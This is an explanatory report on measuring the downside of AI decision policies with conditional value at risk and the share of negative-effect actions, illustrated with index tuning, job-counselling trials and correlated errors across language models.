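# Conditional value at risk and the share of negative-effect actions in the evaluation of AI decision systems

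## How a policy is scored by the effects of its actions

An AI decision system takes a description of a situation and picks an action, such as adding particular indexes to a database or sending particular job seekers to a counsellor. Doing nothing also counts as an action. The rule that maps situations to actions is called a *policy*. An engineer may have written it by hand, or a machine-learning system may have learned it from data.

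Nobody knows in advance how each action will turn out, so people who evaluate a policy usually try it on many cases and report the average result. Two policies with the same average can still have very different results from case to case, and two further numbers describe part of that difference. The *share of negative-effect actions* is the fraction of actions that leave things worse than they would otherwise have been. *Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average result in the worst few per cent of cases. Both are only as reliable as the comparison with what would otherwise have happened.

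### Policy, baseline, outcome and effect

The first example is database tuning. An index is an extra data structure that lets a database find rows without reading a whole table. A good index can make a query many times faster, but a poor one can cause the database to switch to a slower way of running it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Practical Effectiveness of LLM-Driven Index Tuning on Microsoft SQL Server*, had the language model GPT-5 choose indexes for four real customer workloads and one public benchmark. They gave the model a query, the table definitions and the current execution plan. Then they built the indexes it recommended, if any, and timed the query.

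In this study, the *policy* is GPT-5 with its prompt, and an *action* is a set of recommended indexes. The *outcome* is the measured result that the evaluator cares about, here the running time of the query. The *baseline* is what would have happened without the policy. Wang and colleagues had two candidate baselines: the indexes that human experts had already created, and the recommendations of Microsoft's tuning program, the Database Tuning Advisor. The *effect* of an action is the difference between the outcome under that action and the outcome under the baseline, signed so that positive means better. For running times, the effect is the number of seconds saved.

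The effect of an action depends on the baseline it is measured against, so any report of how often a policy does harm has to state the baseline. For example, one query took about 10 seconds with its existing indexes, a little over 4 with the best of five GPT-5 recommendations, and about 111 with the Advisor's recommendation. The effect of GPT-5's indexes was therefore about +6 seconds against the existing indexes and about +107 seconds against the Advisor's. The Advisor's indexes had an effect of about −101 seconds against the existing ones.

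The evaluator also decides what counts as one case. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues added GPT-5's indexes to the Advisor's list of candidates and compared the result with the Advisor alone. In one customer workload of 29 queries, 10 ran faster, 11 ran slower and 8 stayed within 5% of their old time, which the researchers counted as unchanged. Here each query is a case. If they had tuned all the queries together and recorded only the total time, speedups in some queries could have hidden slowdowns in others. In a different workload, two queries took up roughly 85% of the running time, so the total would give almost no information about the rest.

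A policy's effect can be uncertain even for a fixed case. Repeated calls to GPT-5 with the same query returned different indexes, and for some queries the worst of five calls pushed the running time past the five-minute limit while the best did not. Counting only the best call scores a policy that nobody could deploy without first testing all five.

The same terms apply to decisions about people. *Private and Public Provision of Counseling to Job Seekers* (Behaghel, Crépon and Gurgand, 2014) reports a French trial with 43,977 job seekers that compared the standard employment service with two intensive programmes, one public and one private. Advisers in the standard service had about 120 clients each and met them monthly, while those in the intensive programmes had at most 40 and met them weekly. The outcome can be scored as 1 if a person finds work within six months and 0 if not. The effect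 of intensive counselling on that person is then +1 if they would find work in that time only with it, −1 if they would find work only with the standard service, and 0 if the outcome would be the same with either.

In this trial the action was an offer, which people could turn down, and 32% of those assigned to the public programme entered it. Among those who entered, the programme raised the rate of finding work by 10.2 percentage points, from around 20%. Averaged over everyone who received the offer, the gain was roughly 3 points. An agency running such a policy controls only who receives the offer, so the policy's mean effect is the gain of roughly 3 points.

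Changing the baseline changes the question here too. Kallus (2022), in *Treatment Effect Risk*, reanalysed the trial as if the private programme were already in place and an agency were considering a switch to the public one. The mean effect of that switch was 1.22 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.35 to 2.8. Kallus also gives a general form that covers any policy. Write *x* for what the system knows about a case, π for the new policy, π₀ for the baseline and *Y*(*a*) for the outcome if somebody takes action *a*. The effect is then

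*Y*(π(*x*)) − *Y*(π₀(*x*)).

When a policy and current practice pick the same action, the effect is zero, so a policy that departs from current practice in one case out of fifty can do harm in at most 2% of cases, however bad its choices are.

### Why one side of the comparison is usually missing

The formula contains two outcomes, and in most settings only one of them happens. Suppose a job seeker enters the public programme and finds work in the fourth month. Nobody will learn whether the same person would have found work under the standard service. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, wrote that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause, and that it is impossible to observe the result of both on the same unit. He called this difficulty the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference, which is now its usual name.

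Holland described two ways round it. The statistical way gives up on the single case and works with a population. Some people get the new treatment and others get the old one, and the analyst compares the two groups. This works because the average of a difference equals the difference of the averages:

E(*Y*₁ − *Y*₀) = E(*Y*₁) − E(*Y*₀),

where *Y*₁ and *Y*₀ are the outcomes under the new and the old treatment. Each term on the right needs only one outcome per person, so a randomised trial can estimate the mean effect without ever seeing an individual one. No such identity holds for the number of people made worse off or for the average of the worst effects, and that is why even a large trial usually leaves both partly unknown.

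The method Holland called the scientific way needs two assumptions. The outcome under the baseline must not depend on when it is measured, and measuring it must not alter what happens next. For example, someone who sees a dark room, flicks the switch and sees the light come on can claim to know both outcomes only by assuming that the room would otherwise have stayed dark. Holland remarked that this belief would weaken if the light had been flickering by itself beforehand. A ten-year-old who has spent a year on one arithmetic course badly violates the second assumption, because the child is no longer untaught and so can't be used to measure the effect of another method from the same starting point.

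### Running the policy and the baseline on the same case

Computer systems often come close to meeting both conditions. An engineer can time a query on a test machine, add an index, time the query again and remove the index. A simulator can return to the same starting state repeatedly. An effect measured this way, by running the policy and the baseline on the same case, is called a *paired difference*.

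Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, used paired differences to judge programs that a language model had written. In one task, requests for AI computation arrive one at a time at a graphics processor with limited room, and the program must accept or reject each one without knowing how many more will come. The outcome is the total value of the accepted requests, and the baseline is first come, first served. The researchers ran the program and the baseline on the same recorded request streams from Microsoft's Azure cloud service and subtracted one total from the other.

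A policy may do badly on a stream because it handled the requests badly, or because the stream held few valuable requests and no rule could have done well. Sorting streams by the policy's raw result mixes these two cases. Sorting by the difference between the policy's result and the older rule's result on the same stream picks out the streams on which the policy did worse than the older rule.

When Karimi and colleagues had the model search for programs with the best mean difference, the programs improved on first come, first served by 29.8% on average but did worse than it on 7.5% of streams, most of them short. The programs rejected low-value requests to save capacity for better ones, which works well on long streams but leaves capacity unused when a stream ends early.

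Replay also requires that the new policy's actions could not have changed the recorded data. *CausalSim* (2022), a paper on simulators that replay recorded data, calls this the exogenous trace assumption. Violating it biases the results. The Azure streams would violate it if, for example, users whose requests were rejected sent them again a minute later. A policy that rejected more requests would then receive a different stream from the recorded one, but the replay would still use the recording.

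The other limit is the time that measurement takes. Wang and colleagues found that checking recommended indexes by building them and running the queries often took far longer than producing the recommendations, mostly because building indexes is slow. A company that can measure both sides of the comparison may still choose to do so for only a sample of its decisions.

### Two policies with the same mean effect

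Suppose two policies, A and B, have each taken 100 actions, and we know the effect of every action relative to a common baseline.

| Policy | Effect of the action | Number of actions | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | 80 | +240 |
| A | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| A | −20 | 5 | −100 |
| B | +2 | 90 | +180 |
| B | −4 | 10 | −40 |

Both totals come to +140, so both policies have a mean effect of +1.4 per action. They would tie on a leaderboard that ranks by the mean.

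Which policy is better depends on the application. Suppose the effects are measured in seconds saved per query. If the queries run overnight and only the finishing time matters, the two policies are equally good. If a customer is waiting and gives up after a delay of ten seconds, policy A loses that customer five times in a hundred and policy B never does. But an operator who must investigate every slowdown, large or small, has less work with A. The 15 zeros in A's record could be cases where A acted without effect or cases where it left the baseline alone, and the table doesn't show which.

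The answer turns on facts about the use that the figure +1.4 does not contain.

### Signs and tail levels

In this report, a positive effect is an improvement, so the worst cases have the lowest values and a lower CVaR is worse. Kallus uses the same convention. Much of the literature measures costs or losses instead, so a positive difference is a deterioration and the worst cases have the highest values. Policy A's five bad actions would appear as +20 in such a paper.

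Converting results from papers on losses to the notation used here requires reversing the sign of every effect and of the CVaR, and converting the tail level. Here the tail level α is the share of worst cases that CVaR averages, so α = 5% means the worst twentieth. Papers on losses tend to write the same tail as level 95% because they count the cases below the cut-off. Karimi and colleagues, for instance, define the difference as the new program's cost minus the old one's and work at level 0.95. A worst-case average of +9.2% in their notation is −9.2% at α = 5% here.

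The notation is also easy to confuse. Kallus uses α for the share of worst cases and β for the cut-off that separates them from the rest. The best-known paper on CVaR in finance uses α for the cut-off and β for the level.

### Where the two measures come from

Investment firms in the 1990s commonly stated their risk as *value at risk*, the loss that a portfolio will not exceed with, say, 95% probability. Value at risk does not measure how large the losses beyond that cut-off are. It is also awkward to minimise by computer, because a search can get stuck at a portfolio that is better only than similar ones. In *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (1999, published in the *Journal of Risk* in 2000), the mathematicians R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev proposed minimising the average loss beyond the cut-off instead. They showed that with sampled scenarios the task can reduce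 to linear programming, a routine kind of calculation.

Conditional value at risk already had other names, such as mean shortfall and tail VaR, when Rockafellar and Uryasev wrote their first paper on it. They pointed to similar measures in earlier work on optimisation under uncertainty and noted that the method would apply outside finance. For simplicity, the paper assumed that losses vary smoothly, but the losses in a record of 100 separate actions do not. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) removed that restriction.

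The share of people made worse off comes from a different field, the statistics of treatment effects. It is defined using two possible outcomes for each person, a framework that Holland credited mainly to Donald Rubin's papers from 1974 onwards. Economists and statisticians later asked what data could reveal about the two outcomes jointly, when only one is observed for each person. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, drew on that work and named the measure the *fraction negatively affected*, meaning the share of individuals whose outcome is worse under the new policy than under the old. Kallus was responding to online companies' practice of testing a change on some of their users and adopting it if the average holds steady, and objected that a change with zero average effect may still harm a sizeable group.

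Kallus's *Treatment Effect Risk* combined the two lines of research that same year by using CVaR to average the worst effects of a decision on individuals, as it had been used in finance to average a portfolio's worst losses. Unlike a portfolio's losses, most of these effects cannot be observed.

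## How the two downside measures are defined and what each leaves out

The share of negative-effect actions is P(*D* < 0), where *D* is the effect of an action that a policy takes. Two careful evaluators can apply this definition to the same policy and report very different numbers, because *D* can stand for the realised effect, the expected effect or the individual effect.

### Three versions of the share

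The *realised effect* is the difference between two results that both happened, including any part due to luck. The paired differences that Karimi and colleagues measured on request streams are realised effects.

The *expected effect* of an action is its average effect across all cases in which the system has the same information. If *x* is that information and *a* is the action, the expected effect is E(*D* | *x*, *a*). In studies of people, it corresponds to the subgroup average effect, the mean effect among people with the same recorded characteristics.

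The *individual effect* is the difference the action makes to one person, including any part that depends on unrecorded traits. The fraction negatively affected is the share of people whose individual effect is negative.

Suppose an action has an expected effect of +1, and its realised effects are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 5. Zero lies 0.2 standard deviations below the mean, so the realised effect is negative 42% of the time. If all of a policy's actions are like this one, its share of negative-effect actions is 42% by realised effect and 0% by expected effect. With an expected effect of −1 and the same spread, the share is 58% by realised effect and 100% by expected effect. Using expected rather than realised effects can therefore lower or raise the share.

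An engineer checking whether the system chose badly needs the expected effect, because a good choice sometimes turns out badly, while a support team planning for complaints needs the realised effect. A reported share is nearly useless if readers can't tell which of the two effects it is based on.

### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

In terms of effects, the *value at risk* (VaR) at tail level α is the smallest number *b* for which P(*D* ≤ *b*) is at least α. It marks off the worst α share of effects, which CVaR averages. Kallus writes Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR as follows:

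CVaR = sup over *b* of [*b* + E min(*D* − *b*, 0)/α].

The formula gives the highest value of the bracket over all possible cut-offs *b*. The term min(*D* − *b*, 0) is the amount by which an effect falls short of *b*, written as a negative number, and is zero otherwise.

Raising *b* by a small amount *h* adds *h* to the bracket through the first term and subtracts *h* × P(*D* ≤ *b*)/α through the second, because every effect below *b* now falls short of it by *h* more. The bracket therefore rises while less than α of the effects lie below *b* and falls once more than α do, so it peaks at the value at risk. If exactly α of the effects lie at or below the value at risk, dividing by α makes the second term the average shortfall within the tail. Subtracting that shortfall from the value at risk gives the average effect within the tail, which is CVaR.

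The bracket has a single peak, possibly with a flat top, so a computer can find it by always moving uphill. Rockafellar and Uryasev pointed out that there is no need to calculate the value at risk beforehand, because this search also finds it. Since CVaR is the highest value of the bracket, a bad guess at the cut-off can only make a policy look worse than it is.

Policy A has 80 effects of +3, 15 of 0 and 5 of −20. At α = 10%, the bracket is −20 for *b* = −20. For *b* = 0 it is 0 + (0.05 × −20)/0.10 = −10. For *b* = 3 it is 3 + (0.05 × −23 + 0.15 × −3)/0.10 = −13. It is largest at *b* = 0, so A has a value at risk of 0 and a CVaR of −10.

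### Ties at the cut-off

A's worst ten actions are the five at −20 and any five of the fifteen at zero. Their average is −10, which agrees with the formula. CVaR includes only as many of the tied zeros as are needed to fill the tail. Averaging every effect at or below the cut-off would instead include all fifteen zeros and give −5, while averaging only the effects strictly below the cut-off would exclude them all and give −20.

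Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, wrote this rule out explicitly. With *b* as the value at risk, and with their signs matched to those used here, the tail average is

[E(*D* × 1{*D* ≤ *b*}) + *b*(α − P(*D* ≤ *b*))]/α,

where 1{*D* ≤ *b*} is 1 for effects at or below the cut-off and 0 for the others. The last term removes the surplus ties. For policy B, which had 90 effects of +2 and 10 of −4, the value at α = 5% is (−0.4 + 0.2)/0.05 = −4.

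Splitting the ties also makes the measure more stable. Exactly 5% of A's effects are −20 and the next worst are 0, so any number from −20 to 0 separates the worst 5% from the rest. Acerbi and Tasche showed that in such a case the cut-off never settles as the sample grows. For A, it would keep jumping between −20 and 0, while the average of the worst 5% would settle at −20.

### The measures for policies A and B

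| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean effect | +1.4 | +1.4 |
| Share of negative-effect actions | 5% | 10% |
| VaR at α = 5% | −20 | −4 |
| CVaR at α = 5% | −20 | −4 |
| VaR at α = 10% | 0 | −4 |
| CVaR at α = 10% | −10 | −4 |
| Average loss when the effect is negative | 20 | 4 |
| Expected loss per action | 1.0 | 0.4 |

A ranks better on the share, and B ranks better on CVaR. B has the higher CVaR at every tail level α below 100%, and at 100% both figures equal the mean. A ranks better on value at risk at 10% because its five bad actions lie beyond the cut-off. A's value at risk would be 0 even if each of them had caused a loss of 2,000.

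The last two rows of the table connect the measures. The *expected loss* counts every gain as zero and averages what remains, and it splits into two factors:

expected loss = share × average loss when negative.

The expected loss is 5% × 20 = 1.0 for A and 10% × 4 = 0.4 for B. The share of negative-effect actions uses only the first factor, how often losses occur, while CVaR combines their frequency and size. Setting *b* = 0 in the formula shows that CVaR is never below −(expected loss)/α. It equals that bound when cases with zero effect fill the rest of the tail, as they do for A at α = 10%.

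CVaR combines the frequency and size of harm, so the share can't be calculated from it. Suppose a policy has an effect of −24 in 1% of cases, +1 in 4% and +3 in the rest. Its effects in the worst 5% of cases average −4, the same as B's, but it does harm a tenth as often. CVaR can even be positive for a policy that sometimes does harm. For example, Karimi and colleagues had a language model search for programs with the best 95th percentile of paired differences. The resulting programs gained 4.1% on average over their worst 5% of streams but did worse than the older rule on 0.2% of streams.

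### What a materiality threshold changes

The share of negative-effect actions counts a loss of a millisecond the same as a loss of an hour, which makes it very sensitive to measurement noise. Suppose a policy makes no change to the database in half of all cases, and the two timings of each unchanged query differ randomly by a few milliseconds. About half of those differences will be negative, so noise alone adds about 25 percentage points to the share.

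A *materiality threshold* *m* fixes this by counting only effects below −*m*. The index-tuning study by Wang and colleagues similarly treated changes within 5% as no change. The share then partly reflects severity, but someone who picks *m* after seeing the results can choose which policy has the lower share. With *m* = 1, the share is still 5% for A and 10% for B, but with *m* = 5, it stays at 5% for A and drops to 0% for B.

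CVaR hardly reacts to such a threshold. Setting every loss smaller than *m* to zero raises it by at most *m*.

### The tail of the outcome and the tail of the effect

CVaR also depends on which quantity the evaluator sorts. *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Berden and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two routes. Route A always takes 30 minutes. The other route takes 40 minutes on nine days out of ten and 5 minutes on the tenth, when a fast tunnel is open. When cases are sorted by travel time, the worst 10% average 30 minutes for route A and 40 for the tunnel route, so route A looks safer.

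If we instead measure each route against the best choice in hindsight, a baseline that nobody could follow in practice, route A loses nothing on ordinary days and 25 minutes on the one day in ten when the tunnel is open. The tunnel route loses 10 minutes on ordinary days and nothing when the tunnel is open. The CVaR of the effect at α = 10% is −25 for route A and −10 for the tunnel route, which reverses the earlier ranking and favours the tunnel route. The share again favours the opposite route from the CVaR, since the effect is negative on 10% of days for route A and 90% for the tunnel route. The mean also favours route A, which loses an average of 2.5 minutes a day, compared with 9 for the tunnel route. The example is artificial, but it shows that a single rare event can dominate a CVaR when the baseline is perfect hindsight.

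In studies of people, an analyst can compute the CVaR of outcomes among those who received a new treatment and subtract the CVaR among those who received the old one. The worst-off people under the two treatments may differ, so the result is not the average effect on any particular group. It can still guide a decision if the aim is to keep the lowest outcomes high. *Conditional Counterfactual Mean Embeddings* (2026) compares policies by a criterion of this kind and notes that subgroup average effects do not determine the lower tails. In its simulation, a policy based on those averages treated everyone, and it fell further behind the best policy as the tail level shrank.

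Averaging within subgroups also affects the CVaR of the effect, but unlike with the share, it can only make the result look better. Kallus proved that the CVaR of subgroup average effects is never below the CVaR of individual effects. He illustrates the gap with normally distributed outcomes that have variance 1 under either treatment and correlation ρ between a person's two outcomes. CVaR at α = 10% is then the mean effect minus 1.75 × √(2 − 2ρ). If the mean effect is zero, CVaR is 0 when ρ = 1, about −2.5 when ρ = 0 and −3.5 when ρ = −1.

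### Coherence

In finance, mathematicians call a measure of risk *coherent* if it meets four conditions. The conditions express risk as a positive number, which here is −CVaR. A policy that does at least as well as another in every case must not have a higher risk. Adding a certain gain of 3 to every effect must lower the risk by 3. Doubling every effect must double the risk. The risk of two activities together must not exceed the sum of their separate risks, a condition called *subadditivity*. Acerbi and Tasche proved that CVaR meets all four conditions for any distribution, provided that it splits ties as described above.

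Value at risk is not subadditive, which means that the combined risk of two systems can be worse than the sum of their separate risks. Suppose two independent systems each tune one database, and each has a 4% chance of losing 100 seconds and otherwise has no effect. At α = 5%, each has a value at risk of 0, because its chance of a loss is below 5%. The chance that at least one of them causes a loss is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, so their combined value at risk is −100. A manager who checked each system by its value at risk would approve both and then find that the pair breaches the limit. CVaR reflects the possible loss even when each system is checked separately. It is −80 for each system and about −103 for the pair, which is better than the sum of −160.

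The share meets the conditions on better policies and on combined activities but fails the other two. Doubling every loss leaves it unchanged.

Subadditivity is useful for evaluating AI systems because it allows conclusions about comparisons that nobody has run. The gap between a new program and the best possible result is the gap between the old program and the best possible result, plus the effect of the switch. Coherence then gives

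CVaR(new − best) ≥ CVaR(old − best) + CVaR(new − old).

If the last term is positive, the new program's worst gaps to the optimum are smaller on average than the old one's, and showing this doesn't require computing the optimum. Karimi and colleagues built a certification method on this inequality and noted that no such inequality holds for percentiles. They checked the method on 28,000 server-placement problems small enough to solve exactly. In all five runs, the true improvement in the tail was larger than the guaranteed one.

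The guarantee is restrictive because CVaR can't be positive if at least α of the effects are zero or negative. A policy that keeps the baseline action in 5% of cases therefore can't earn the certificate at α = 5%, however good its other actions are. The same holds if the baseline is already optimal in that share of cases. In one scheduling problem, Karimi and colleagues showed that the baseline rule was optimal on 35.5% of the test cases, so they gave up on certifying an improvement at that level before they started searching.

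Whether anyone should care about tails depends on the use, and coherence doesn't settle it. The ordinary mean is coherent too, as Huang, Liu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits*. *Reference-Dependent Utility Optimization for Goal-Oriented Communication Systems* (2026) distinguishes the axioms of decision theory, which describe how someone ranks uncertain prospects, from the coherence axioms, which describe how a risk score behaves. *An Axiomatic Foundation for the Expected Shortfall* gives four economic axioms that only CVaR, which banks call expected shortfall, satisfies. One of these axioms rules out any reward for concentration, and someone who rejects it has no reason from the theorem to use CVaR.

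### Why CVaRs do not average

The mean effect of a policy across two groups is the weighted average of the group means, and the share behaves the same way. CVaR does not. Take policy B again, and a policy C with an effect of −20 in 1% of cases and 0 in the rest. Both have a CVaR of −4 at α = 5%. If an operator sends half of the cases to each, 0.5% of all effects are −20 and 5% are −4. The worst 5% then average

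(0.5% × −20 + 4.5% × −4)/5% = −5.6.

The combined tail is worse than either of its parts because a single cut-off now applies to all cases, so C's rare disasters replace some of B's milder losses in the tail. Mandi and colleagues prove more generally that averaging the CVaRs of separate contexts never overstates the severity of the overall tail, and understates it whenever no single cut-off suits all the contexts.

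Besbes and Rieger (2026), in *How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?*, apply CVaR to policies that learn from a sample. For example, a retailer who sets orders from last year's sales may order too little after an unusually slow year and then run out of stock in a week of normal demand. Testing one trained policy at a time and averaging the CVaRs misses part of this risk from unlucky training data. In their numerical examples, the missing part made up roughly 74% to 97% of the gap between the learned policy and an ideal one that knew the true distribution. If the owner of a system retrains it every month and cares about the whole series of versions, an evaluator should therefore pool the effects from all of them before computing CVaR.

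### Scoring a forecast of the tail

The same arithmetic makes forecasts of CVaR hard to score. If an evaluator scores predictions of a policy's mean effect by their squared error, the true mean gets the lowest average score over many cases. Absolute error does the same for the median, and a version that weights overestimates and underestimates differently does so for value at risk. Acerbi and Szekely call a statistic *elicitable* if it minimises the expected value of some scoring function. They recount that risk professionals first heard of the idea in 2011, after a proof that value at risk is elicitable and CVaR is not.

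Policies B and C, which both have a CVaR of −4, show why. Suppose a scoring function gave the best expected score only to a forecast equal to the true CVaR. A forecast of −4 would then score best for both policies. The expected score on an equal mixture of B and C is the average of their expected scores, so −4 would also score best for the mixture. But the mixture's CVaR is −5.6, so no such scoring function exists.

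The obstacle disappears if the forecaster has to state the cut-off as well. B has a value at risk of −4 and C has a value at risk of 0, so the correct forecasts for the two policies now differ. One scoring function that works for a stated cut-off *b* and a stated tail average *c* is

*S* = e^*c* × [*c* − 1 − *b* − min(*D* − *b*, 0)/α].

For any fixed *c*, the expected score is lowest at the *b* that maximises *b* + E min(*D* − *b*, 0)/α. By Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, that *b* is the value at risk and the maximum is CVaR. With this *b*, the expected score is e^*c* × (*c* − 1 − CVaR), which falls until *c* reaches CVaR and rises afterwards. A forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by reporting both numbers honestly.

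Bank regulators ran into this problem when they replaced value at risk with expected shortfall. *Cutting edge*, an introduction to a paper by Acerbi and Szekely, describes the compromise, in which banks would calculate their capital from expected shortfall but test their models against value at risk, leaving the tail untested. For AI systems, the difficulty arises when a model predicts its own tail risk or when somebody trains it to, but an evaluator who has measured the effects can average the worst ones.

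### Success-or-failure scores

Many tests of AI systems score each task as 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the failure rate is *f*, the worst α share of scores contains all the failures that fit, and successes fill any remaining room. Hence

CVaR = max(α − *f*, 0)/α.

At α = 5%, a system that fails 2% of the time has a CVaR of 0.6, while systems that fail 10% and 50% of the time both have a CVaR of 0. CVaR therefore adds no information to the failure rate, and it cannot distinguish between systems whose failure rates exceed α. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021) proves the equivalent result for classification errors. *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (2024) also concludes that either every model under consideration has the same CVaR or the models with the best CVaR are exactly those with the lowest error rate.

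Individual effects of −1, 0 or +1, as in the job-counselling example, behave in much the same way. If the harmed and the unaffected together make up at least α of the population, CVaR is the higher of −1 and −(share harmed)/α, so it adds no information beyond the share.

*Boosted CVaR Classification* also shows that randomising a classifier's answers can lower its CVaR, but the improvement is partly an illusion. Suppose a classifier randomises its answers so that it has a 10% chance of getting each example wrong. If the evaluator records the average error for each example, every example has a loss of 0.1, so the average loss over the worst 5% is also 0.1. A fixed classifier that always gets the same 10% of examples wrong has a loss of 1 in its worst 5%. Both make the same number of mistakes on average, and the random classifier looks safer only because the evaluator used expected results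 instead of actual ones.

Even with graded scores, CVaR can add no information beyond the mean. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) show in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* that if results below the best possible score are rarer than α, CVaR equals (mean − (1 − α) × best score)/α, so for a fixed α and best score it depends only on the mean. They found this pattern in language-model reviews of financial calculations, where some questions almost always had the same result. The pattern was much weaker in a set of multiple-choice questions with graded scores, where poor results were more frequent.

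### Tails per step and tails per episode

An AI agent often takes many actions in one task, and the evaluator has to decide whether a case is a step or a whole episode. Suppose an episode has 20 steps, and each step has a 1% chance of costing 10 and otherwise no effect. Counted by step, the share is 1% and CVaR at α = 5% is −2. These figures fit very different episodes, depending on how the failures cluster:

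| How failures occur | Share of episodes with a negative effect | CVaR of the episode total at α = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Independently at each step | 18% | about −13.6 |
| All 20 steps fail together in 1% of episodes | 1% | −40 |

The independent failures spoil far more episodes, while the clustered ones produce a much worse tail. Per-step reporting cannot distinguish the two, so if users experience whole tasks, the evaluator has to add up the effects within each episode before calculating either measure.

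Calculating the tail of an episode also requires tracking the reward accumulated so far. Bourigault and colleagues apply the cut-off to the total return. If the cut-off is *q* and the next step's reward is *R*, the cut-off for the remaining steps is *q* − *R*. Two runs that reach the same state with different accumulated rewards can therefore contribute differently to the tail.

The effect of a single step within an episode is also hard to measure because later steps depend on it. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, compares each action with a safe default fixed in advance, such as saving an email as a draft instead of sending it. The comparison also fixes the policy that the agent follows afterwards. The risk assigned to an action therefore depends on both the default and that policy.

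### Why CVaR can be inconsistent over time

An agent that uses CVaR to choose between plans can switch plans without learning anything that should affect the choice. Suppose it has two plans for repairing a database. Half of all databases turn out to be easy, and on those both plans have an effect of 0. On a hard database, plan X has an effect of −12 in 10% of cases and plan Y has an effect of −20 in 5% of cases. Otherwise the effect is 0.

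Before the agent inspects the database, plan X has a 5% chance of −12 and plan Y has a 2.5% chance of −20. At α = 5%, the CVaR is −12 for X and −10 for Y, so the agent chooses Y. It then finds that the database is hard. The CVaR is now −12 for X and −20 for Y, so the agent switches to X. If the database had been easy, the plans would have tied, so X is at least as good as Y whatever the inspection shows, even though Y had the better CVaR beforehand.

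Chen calls a measure of risk *time-consistent* if a plan that is no riskier than another in every situation that may arise later is also no riskier now. The mean satisfies this condition because the mean now is the average of the means in those later situations. CVaR fails it because the 5% tail of all cases is a different set from the 5% tail of the hard cases.

The usual fix is for the agent to work backwards. It calculates a risk for each situation at the last step, treats those risks as the outcomes of the step before, and repeats this back to the first step. Doing this with CVaR in the example gives −12 for X and −20 for Y both before and after the inspection, so the agent chooses X both times. But −20 is no longer the average of the worst 5% of Y's episodes, which is −10. Chen's own model mostly uses an exponential measure at each step instead. This measure is consistent over time but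 not coherent, because doubling all losses doesn't necessarily double the risk.

An evaluator who reports the CVaR of finished episodes doesn't need time consistency, since nobody revises a plan during the calculation. Time consistency matters when an agent, or a gate that approves the agent's actions, recalculates CVaR at every step.

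## When an average is enough and when it is not

Policies A and B both gain 1.4 per action on average, but A's worst 5% of actions lose 20 each and B's lose 4. Whether that difference should affect the choice between them depends on what the numbers measure, how many actions the operator takes, and whether the actions tend to fail together.

### Two arguments for the mean

Expected utility theory gives the most direct argument for ignoring the difference. A *utility* measures how much someone values an outcome, on a scale built from their choices between gambles. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, traces the theory to John von Neumann's axioms of rational preference, one of which rules out circular choices. Anyone who satisfies the axioms chooses the option with the highest average utility. The scale already includes any dislike of large losses. If A's −20 is a utility,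 a 5% chance of it cancels a sure gain of 1, and an extra penalty for the tail would count that dislike twice.

The other argument is that many small independent decisions average out. One action of policy A has a standard deviation of 5.02, so the average of 100 independent actions has a standard deviation of 0.502. The worst 5% of a normal distribution lies on average 2.063 standard deviations below its mean. The worst 5% of batches therefore average

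1.4 − 2.063 × 0.502 ≈ +0.36 per action.

An exact calculation gives about +0.26. This differs from the normal approximation because A's losses are rare and large, so the normal curve fits them imperfectly. With either method, the bad batches still make a gain on average. But A needs batches of about 70 independent actions before the worst 5% of batches break even.

In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) make the same point with a coin toss that pays $1,000 on heads and costs $750 on tails. Many people would refuse one such bet but accept a hundred. The chance of ending with a loss falls from 50% for one toss to under 7% for a hundred. They suggest that if AI agents let people make key decisions far more often, even cautious people may start to behave more like people who maximise the average outcome.

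### When decisions fail together

If all 100 of A's actions share one cause of failure, the batch is as risky as a single action, and its worst 5% of outcomes average −20. For example, a software update could make the same kind of index harmful in every database.

Partial dependence is enough to do most of the damage. If any two effects have correlation ρ and each has variance σ², the average of *n* effects has variance

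σ² × [1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)ρ].

With ρ = 0.1, the average of 100 actions varies as much as the average of about nine independent ones. Adding more actions cannot reduce the variance below that of ten independent ones, because the second term does not shrink as *n* grows.

Using models from several developers may not restore independence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies.

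That measure leaves out how often both models are wrong at once, which matters more for pooling. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by dividing the number of cases in which both models give the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one is wrong.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three developers' models on 568 forecasting questions. These correlations probably overstate how much the models make the same mistakes. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model, so two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

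Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job description. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank them, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, and 20 perfectly accurate firms would all have rejected the same 75%. The simulation shows that using different models does not make decisions independent, but it doesn't show how many of the shared rejections were mistakes.

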